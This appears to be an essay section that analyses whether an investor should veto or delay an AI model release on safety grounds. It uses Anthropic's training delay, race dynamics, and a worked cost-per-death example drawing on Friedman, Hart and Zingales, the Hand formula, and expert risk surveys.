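Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with the progress on safety. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident had prompted it. The company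 also moved more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9 per cent, and closed at $106.45. The gain added nearly $190 billion to the company's value. Few investors would pay that much for the news that a model will arrive six weeks late, so the rise is doubtful evidence that investors like safety or that they profited from the delay.

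Other news may have moved the price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts were sceptical, but an investor who believed them might well have bought shares on Monday morning. Amodei also used his announcement to call for regulation that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Any shareholders who had feared a longer pause may have been relieved that it would last only six weeks.

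Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement with an *event study*. They compare the share's return on the day with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *b* measures how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers normally estimate both from months of earlier trading, but Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks. Researchers could borrow estimates from similar companies, but the result would still combine the effects of everything investors learned that day. If the delay lowered the shares by 2 per cent and the rumours raised them by 18 per cent, the combined effect would almost exactly match the actual price change.

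The real cost of the delay could also be far too small to see in the share price. Suppose the new model would add $20 billion a year to Anthropic's revenue, a fifth of it profit. A six-week delay would put off about $2.3 billion in sales and $460 million in profit, and that profit is less than 0.05 per cent of the company's value. A newly listed share can easily move by a hundred times that percentage in an afternoon.

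The cost would be much larger if rivals used the six weeks to win customers permanently. If that lowered Anthropic's value by 3 per cent, its shareholders would lose about $40 billion. So the cost depends mainly on how loyal the customers are, which we can't measure from one day's stock trading.

Better evidence would start with Anthropic's forecasts, made before it decided on the delay, of its revenue with and without a delay. Outsiders could later compare these with how many customers left and how many returned once the model came out. This test would be feasible because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time and its five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times. It would also help to know whether Anthropic used the computers set aside for training to serve paying customers during the delay. The company has to pay for the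 computers either way, so the delay cost less if they were used than if they stood idle.

A single delay would still prove little, because the next model might succeed or fail for other reasons. Researchers would need to compare several delays at different companies, including some that ended badly. An investor with a blocking right could do something similar on a small scale by asking the chief executive to write down what she expects a veto to cost and later checking her estimate.

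Even good evidence from Anthropic would apply only loosely to a veto. Amodei chose when to delay and presented the delay as a sign of high standards. If an outside fund had forced the same six-week delay on him after a public quarrel, investors might have seen a company in conflict with its owners, and the shares might have fallen.

### The argument that rivals will take the lead

The companies have long argued that holding back alone does little good. A cautious company that falls behind loses sales and the chance to influence how others build AI. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company at the front raises standards for everyone. If Anthropic dropped out of the leading group, the argument goes, others would still build dangerous models and might take less care.

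Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its rules in February 2026. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change took effect on 24 February, the same day Amodei met Hegseth and held firm on military use.

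In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster. Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down on its own. Yet Anthropic also admitted that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning shows how likely the outcome is. Still, together they fairly describe the problem that moving slowly may ruin the business while moving quickly may be dangerous.

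David Sacks, a former Trump official, thinks slowing down would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Amodei partly agrees. In his September essay, he wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and threaten national security.

The argument is strongest against a long pause by a single company and weaker against a short one. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so competition with China isn't enough reason to reject it, though it might be enough to reject a year's delay. Leads among American companies are smaller, rarely more than a few months according to Amodei. A company three months ahead of a rival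 would lose about half its lead in six weeks.

Delays are also getting more expensive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic's rivals have sped up as much, they now make as much progress in six weeks as they did in twelve a year earlier. This gives a company more reason to keep delays short, but it is also a reason to delay, because a dangerous capability may appear with half as much warning.

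A rule like the one Anthropic adopted in February has a further weakness. If two companies are level and each promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both would rather slow down together than race. Amodei's essays come closer to Yale's original guidelines than the February policy does, because he asks governments and competitors to slow down together.

His November proposals give a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do by itself. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. Its critics consider this far too little, and more than a hundred people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. But 14 days is more than the February policy seemed to promise from a company without a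 clear lead.

How much investors lose when a company holds back also depends on what its rivals are doing. OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model only two months before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, so both companies had given up time. When a chief executive warns a fund that a veto would hand the market to a rival, the fund should ask whether that rival is also holding back.

Some investors also own part of the rival. Microsoft, for example, is a major owner of OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic's November sale. If Anthropic's delay drove customers to OpenAI, Microsoft could gain more on one holding than it lost on the other. Any gain on the rival's shares reduces what such an investor gives up by blocking a decision. But the investor would have to convince Anthropic's other shareholders that it was acting for safety and not to help OpenAI.

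## A worked example: one fund, one veto and a release that may be unsafe

The figures in this example are invented, because no AI company has published the ones an investor would need to weigh a veto against the danger of a release. They illustrate how the answer depends on the inputs and are not estimates of what any real release would cost or how many people it would endanger.

A fund owns 5 per cent of an AI company worth $500 billion. The company wants to release a model that might help someone spread a deadly virus, and its testers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the release will kill a million people. With three more months, the engineers could improve the safeguards and halve that chance. The fund can try to block the release for those three months by withholding its consent. This would cut the company's value by 2 per cent, or $10 billion. The fund's share of that loss would be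 $0.5 billion. The block has a 60 per cent chance of working. We assume for now that the loss is the same even if the company gets around the block.

### The cost of each death averted

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected harm of 1,000 deaths. The delay would prevent half of them if the block held, and the block holds 60 per cent of the time:

0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 300 expected deaths averted

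The veto would very probably save nobody, because there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the release would have killed no one anyway. The fund gives up $0.5 billion to lower the chance of a disaster by 3 in 10,000.

If only the fund's loss counts, each death averted costs about $1.7 million. If every shareholder's loss counts, it costs about $33 million.

Governments make a similar calculation when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. American officials use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure. The department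 updates it as prices and incomes rise, and in 2012 it was $9.1 million.

By this standard, the veto is well worth its cost at $1.7 million a death, but at $33 million it costs more than twice what an American regulator would normally think worth paying. The danger and the delay are the same in both cases, so whether the veto is worth its cost depends entirely on whose losses we count.

The lower figure counts all of the lives but only a twentieth of the money. This is partly justified, because a cost limit concerns what the fund itself must give up. But Bob is the only one who loses money when he wrecks his Bugatti, while the fund's veto also costs other people $9.5 billion. Some of them are saving for retirement, and the fund can't ignore their losses.

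The higher figure may overstate the loss to investors as a whole, because customers who can't wait three months may buy from a rival, whose shareholders then gain. If half of the $10 billion moves to rivals, investors as a whole lose $5 billion, or about $17 million for each death averted, which is close to the official value.

### When the duty lapses

Under Scheffler's formula, the fund must block the release only if the benefit to others is more than *M* times the cost to itself. At the official value, 300 lives are worth $4.26 billion, which is about 8.5 times the fund's $0.5 billion cost. A fund with an *M* of 5 must therefore veto the release, while one with an *M* of 10 may sign.

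The values of *M* between 10 and 30, which required Bob to throw the switch but allowed the traveller to keep his leg, would all allow this fund to sign. But those values were for bystanders. If the fund paid to train the model, its *M* should be lower, and 8.5 leaves a good deal of room.

The fund can't multiply the other shareholders' losses by *M*, because *M* allows a person to favour himself. Their $9.5 billion loss counts among the effects on other people, and it exceeds the $4.26 billion benefit even before the fund counts its own loss. If the fund gives the other shareholders' losses full weight, no value of *M* requires it to block.

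The fund could reasonably give the other owners' money less than full weight, because the profit they would lose comes from putting strangers in danger. With an *M* of 1, the fund must block if it values a dollar of their losses at less than about 40 cents. With an *M* of 5, that threshold falls to about 19 cents.

We could also treat the owners as a single group that is about to endanger the public. The duty then lapses at an *M* of 0.43, so the group would have to block the release only if it had to give the victims' losses more than twice as much weight as its own. Requiring that much weight would be reasonable if the owners were going to kill people outright, but it seems too strict for a small risk, since we let people drive to work even though driving sometimes kills pedestrians.

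### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) makes the best-known case for counting the other shareholders' money. It argues that an executive who gives up profit for a social purpose is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the tax, though nobody elected him to do either. Friedman applied this to activist shareholders too, who in his view try to make other shareholders "contribute against their will". A sole proprietor may give up as much of his own profit as he likes, but the fund makes the other owners lose $19 for every dollar it loses itself.

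Friedman also doubted that business people know how to do good. Running a company does not make someone an expert on inflation, just as picking shares does not make a fund manager an expert on viruses. He rejected the argument that some problems are too urgent to leave to politicians. He thought people who made it had failed to persuade a majority and were trying to get what they wanted by undemocratic means.

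The charge of taxation is weaker against a contractual veto than against an executive who surprises his shareholders, because the other owners agreed to the veto when they bought their shares. They have more reason to complain if the clause was written to protect the fund's money, with no mention of safety, but they still knew that the fund could stop a release. Friedman's ideal was a market in which all cooperation is voluntary and nobody can coerce anyone else. By that standard, the release looks more coercive than the veto, because the people who might catch the virus never agreed to the risk.

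Friedman also wanted companies to follow the basic rules of society, including those "embodied in ethical custom". If custom forbids exposing strangers to a serious risk of death for profit, a veto may simply hold the company to rules he accepted. He did not explain how large a risk custom allows, so the fund can't use his essay to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is too much. His doubt about expertise is still a good reason for the fund to pay for independent advice before a veto.

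### Whether shareholders would want the delay

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution may well want a company she partly owns to do the same. If so, a fall in the share price would overstate the other owners' loss from the veto, because some of them would rather have the safer release.

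They model this as a vote between a clean option and a more profitable dirty one. Each shareholder gives the damage to other people a weight λ between 0, for someone who cares only about money, and 1, for someone who cares about strangers' losses as much as her own. She votes for the clean option if

λ > profit given up ÷ damage avoided

The size of her holding doesn't matter, because in the model a 5 per cent owner gets 5 per cent of the profit and is responsible for 5 per cent of the damage. A veto would give up $10 billion in profit to avoid $4.26 billion in damage, so she would vote for it only if her λ exceeded 2.3. No shareholder can have a λ above 1, so in this model even the most public-spirited would vote to release. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, anyone with a λ above about 0.47 would vote for the delay.

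So on these figures the argument does not justify the veto or reduce the loss. In one of Hart and Zingales' examples, a shareholder votes to earn $100 cleanly rather than $150 with $60 of pollution. She thinks the sacrifice is right, but they assume that she gets no warm feeling to make up for the missing $50.

The assumption about responsibility is also hard to apply to a veto. Hart and Zingales adopt it so that concern for society does not overwhelm the profit motive of someone with a few shares. If one fund decides whether the model is released, it is odd to hold that fund responsible for only a twentieth of the deaths. But if the fund is responsible for all the deaths, it is presumably responsible for the whole $10 billion too.

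Their best point against Friedman concerns a different way of doing good. Friedman would let companies make money and leave the owners to give it away. Suppose the fund signs and donates its $0.5 billion to a charity that can save a life for $5,000, close to what the charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated for some of its best programmes. If the charity could use that much money equally well, it would save 100,000 people, compared with 300 for the veto.

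Hart and Zingales reply that this works only when owners can undo the damage separately from the business that caused it. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, and giving the profits to gun control may achieve less than not selling the magazines. Similarly, no donation can recall a released model. This does not fully answer the case for donating, since the charity still saves far more lives. The fuller answer is that a person who endangers others can't make up for it by rescuing somebody else. Planning to give to a malaria charity doesn't entitle a driver to speed past a school. A fund that did nothing to create the danger has a better case for donating instead, but only if it actually donates.

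### An owner with money everywhere else

The fund may also have a selfish reason to block. Large investors own shares in thousands of companies, and a disaster that killed a million people would damage many of those companies. According to the theory of *universal ownership*, such investors gain when one company gives up profit to avoid a larger loss across the rest of their holdings. Gosling (2024) notes in *Universal Owners and Climate Change* that supporters of the theory count AI among the risks it covers.

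Suppose the fund has $500 billion invested elsewhere and would lose 20 per cent of it, or $100 billion, in the disaster. The veto lowers the chance of the disaster by 3 in 10,000, so it saves the rest of the portfolio $30 million on average. The fund's shares in the AI company might also become worthless in a disaster, and protecting those is worth another $7.5 million. After subtracting both benefits, the veto still costs the fund more than $460 million.

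The offset is small because a disaster affects a portfolio only through lost money. In this example, the fund loses $100,000 for each person who dies, less than a hundredth of the official value of a life. To recover the whole $0.5 billion, it would need about $8.3 trillion in other assets. Only the very largest asset managers handle that much, and the money belongs to their clients.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2021) gives reasons to think that real funds would give the harm even less weight. They hold more shares in rich countries than in poor ones, so a disaster that mostly killed people in poor countries would hurt them less. A fund that presses a company to change also pays for the effort, while competing funds share the benefit. And investors care less about losses far in the future than society should. Tallarita calculates that a fund owning 1 per cent of the economy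 would pay $777 million today to avoid $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150 at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, but only $1.6 million at the 7 per cent typical of private investors. If the virus were likely to appear in twenty years instead of soon after the release, discounting at 7 per cent would reduce the fund's $30 million to less than $8 million.

Gosling proposes two tests for investors who rely on universal ownership. Achieving their goal must plausibly improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns, and they must plausibly be able to achieve it. He thinks climate investors have trouble meeting both tests, especially with the common goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A fund with a veto does better on the second test, because it has a 60 per cent chance of delaying a particular release, but it fails the first by a wide margin. If it blocks the release, its reason should be to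 protect the people at risk, and it should admit that blocking will hurt its portfolio.

The fund's shares in rivals may offset more of its loss than avoiding the disaster does. If competitors gain $3 billion of what the company loses and the fund also owns 5 per cent of them, it gets back $150 million, compared with $30 million from avoiding the disaster. The veto then costs it about $350 million.

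### If the company gets around the veto

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned as chief executive within days, so a fund might well think a 60 per cent chance that the block holds is optimistic. The table shows how the results change with that chance if the loss stays the same.

| Chance the block holds | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death, fund's loss only | Cost per death, all shareholders | *M* at which the duty lapses, fund's loss only |
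|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | $10 million | $200 million | 1.4 |
| 30% | 150 | $3.3 million | $67 million | 4.3 |
| 60% | 300 | $1.7 million | $33 million | 8.5 |
| 90% | 450 | $1.1 million | $22 million | 12.8 |

If only the fund's loss counts, the veto is worth using at an *M* of 1 even if it has just a 1 in 10 chance of holding. If everyone's loss counts, it is too expensive even when certain to hold, because it would still cost $20 million per death prevented.

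The table makes weak vetoes look expensive because it counts the full loss even if the company releases the model on time. Suppose instead that the fund loses money only if the block succeeds. Its expected loss is then 60 per cent of $0.5 billion, or $300 million, which is $1 million for each of the 300 deaths averted. The cost per death averted is the same at any other chance of success, because the expected loss and the expected benefit change in proportion.

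A bypass can do harm, though. Suppose that whenever the block fails, a partner releases the model with weaker safeguards, which raises the original danger by half, adding 500 expected deaths. With a 40 per cent chance of failure, the veto prevents 300 expected deaths but causes 200, so the fund pays $5 million for each of the 100 deaths prevented on balance. If the weaker safeguards instead raised the danger by three-quarters, the veto would save nobody on balance.

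A buyer can also get around a company's more cautious shareholders by taking it over. Hart and Zingales describe a buyer who cares only about profit and bids for a company that has chosen the cleaner option. If the delay leaves the AI company worth $490 billion, he could offer $495 billion and release the model at once. Each small shareholder accepts, because her shares won't decide the outcome and she may get a worse price if she holds out. The company can therefore be sold even though most of its owners would have voted against the release. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and add that American court decisions and takeover defences have made such bids much harder. A fund whose veto covers mergers can stop the sale.

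### What people lose by waiting

A delay may also lead to deaths. Suppose the model would help doctors diagnose illnesses and save 100 people a month from the day of its release. If the block holds for three months, it saves 500 people from the virus, but 300 patients die. The net gain is 200 lives, or 120 after allowing for the chance of a bypass. Each life saved costs the fund about $4.2 million, and the duty lapses at an *M* of 3.4. If the model would save 500 people in those three months, the veto would save no lives on net.

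The chief executive will probably list many benefits, and the fund should ask which ones a veto would actually delay. Some patients could use an older model, and the company might let hospitals use the new one under supervision while everybody else waits. If hospitals could get most of the benefit that way, the fund can leave most of the 300 deaths out of its calculation.

The fund should ask the same question about the danger. If a rival already sells a model that would help the same person spread the same virus, a three-month delay removes much less than half of the risk. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that a competitor would otherwise do. Their model does suggest that a company gives up less by rejecting the dirty option when competition has driven prices down, because that option then earns less. If several similar models are already on sale at low prices,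 three months without another one may cost far less than $10 billion.

### Using the veto again and again

If the company releases an equally dangerous model every three months, the chance of at least one disaster in three years is about 1.2 per cent. Vetoing all twelve releases would avert 3,600 expected deaths and cost the fund about 21 per cent of its stake. Each death averted would still cost only about $1.5 million. A fund that considers each release separately will therefore veto every time, as Cullity's iterative test predicts.

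A fund that also counts what it has already given up might set a total limit of 10 per cent of its stake. At 2 per cent per veto, that allows five vetoes, which the fund should save for the worst releases. The drawback of a total limit is that the fund may have to let through a 1 in 1,000 danger now to be able to stop a 1 in 100 danger next year.

Repeated vetoes probably also become less effective, because the company has time to look for ways around them. If the chance that a veto holds falls by ten percentage points each time, from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, five vetoes avert 1,000 expected deaths instead of 1,500. The fifth costs the fund $4.6 million per expected death averted.

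### Learned Hand's barge

American judges have their own way of comparing the burden of a precaution with the danger. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge of it had been away for twenty-one hours.

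Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He wrote that the answer depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded and the days were short. He remarked that a barge must not be the attendant's prison, and he denied that there was any general rule about leaving one unattended.

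*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI. *B* becomes the cost of safeguards such as filters or human oversight, and an AI system's own risk assessments can serve as evidence of *P* and *L*. Here, the testers' report would also serve as evidence of both. A company can't avoid liability under the test by showing that its rivals are no more careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

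If the AI company considers delaying its own release, *B* is the full $10 billion. At the official value of a life, *P* × *L* is 1,000 deaths times $14.2 million, or $14.2 billion. The delay removes only half of the danger, so it prevents $7.1 billion of harm, which is less than it costs. The formula gives a sensible answer only if we compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Comparing the $10 billion with the full $14.2 billion would make it seem careless not to wait. On these numbers the company could probably defend releasing the model, unless it had a cheaper safeguard.

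The test also measures the care taken by someone who already owes a duty, so it does not oblige a shareholder to use a veto. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden of taking care was the only one of the three factors anyone could ever measure, and that often even this was impossible.

Very large disasters pose a further problem, because the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damages exceed everything the company has. A million deaths at the official value come to $14.2 trillion, more than 28 times the company's value of $500 billion. If the company paid out everything it had, the victims' families would get $500,000 for each death. A company that cared only about its own losses would therefore count the disaster as a $500 billion loss. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss is worth $250 million, a fortieth of what the delay costs.

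Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that a 1957 American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. This makes it easier to pay victims quickly, but an accident can still do far more damage than the cap covers. When the courts can't make a company pay for the harm it risks, an investor with a veto may be one of the few people who can make it wait.

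### Small chances of vast harm

Both the Hand formula and the fund's calculation treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 certain deaths. This can lead to absurd results when the numbers are extreme. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he promises his victim an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for the victim's wallet today. The victim hardly believes him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of getting it seems worth a wallet.

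An opponent of the release could do much the same. If he claimed that the model had a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected harm would be 8,000 deaths, eight times as many as in the example. He could make this claim without any test results, as long as he described a frightening scenario that nobody could quite rule out.

One response is to ignore any chance below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die in the next day, which such men seemed not to worry about. The fund's veto would exceed this threshold, since it changes the chance of disaster by 3 in 10,000. But a company could get around the rule by dividing a dangerous release into twenty smaller ones. Each would carry a 1 in 20,000 risk, which the rule would let everyone ignore, but together they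 would be as dangerous as the original.

A better question is what supports the estimate. The mugger has given no reason to believe him, and a larger promise should make him less credible. Testers who have watched a model solve the hard steps in making a virus do have evidence, even if the chance they estimate is small. And 1 in 1,000 is not small by the standards of other dangerous industries, since no airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing.

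The risk does look tiny to each person who bears it. Spread over 8 billion people, it gives each a 1 in 8 million chance of dying. At the American value of a life, removing it entirely would be worth about $1.78 to each person. Hardly anyone would notice so small a sum or campaign for it, which is why a fund manager can end up having to decide about a danger like this without much public protest beforehand.

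### Where the 1 in 1,000 comes from

Every result so far depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the veto averts only 30 expected deaths and costs the fund $17 million per death, more than the official value. If the chance is 1 in 100, it averts 3,000 and costs all the shareholders together only $3.3 million per death. With an *M* of 1, the veto is worth its cost above about 1 in 430 and not worth it below about 1 in 8,500, whether we count the fund's losses or all the shareholders'. Between those figures, the answer depends on whose losses we count.

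Experts disagree by more than that. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. Before the talks at a Harvard event, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

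In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to the fund's question because they asked about the next five years. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, their average estimate was 21.5 per cent.

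If that risk is 20 per cent and is spread equally across 200 major releases over the five years, each release carries a risk of about 1 in 900, which is close to the testers' figure. But the experts estimated the risk across the whole industry, and a few releases may account for nearly all of it. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

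Their definition of catastrophe makes an even larger difference. It includes any of three outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to things such as democracy. At the official value, a million deaths are 142 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. If the 1 in 1,000 chance were of a $100 billion loss with no deaths, the veto would prevent $30 million of expected damage at a cost to the fund of $500 million, and the fund could reasonably sign. The fund therefore has to ask the testers what catastrophe they have in mind as well as how likely it is.

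Better forecasting may not settle the matter soon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats as an open question whether even superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) can usefully estimate how much a model would help with one step of a cyberattack. Few experts know both AI and the field in which it might do harm, and getting careful estimates from them is slow and expensive.

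Suppose half of the fund's advisers put the chance at 1 in 100 and half put it at 1 in 10,000. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, the fund should use the average, about 1 in 200, rather than the geometric midpoint of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 200, the veto averts about 1,500 expected deaths, at a cost of $6.6 million each even when every shareholder's loss counts. Doubt about the danger can therefore strengthen the case for a veto. But averaging also gives a single alarmist a lot of influence, so the fund has to judge how good each adviser's evidence is.

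The fund may be able to get some of that evidence by delaying the release. If the loss grows evenly with time, a two-week delay costs the fund about $77 million. Suppose two weeks of independent testing would reveal which group of advisers is right. The fund could then veto the release if the chance is 1 in 100 and sign if it is 1 in 10,000. In the second case, it would have saved more than $400 million.
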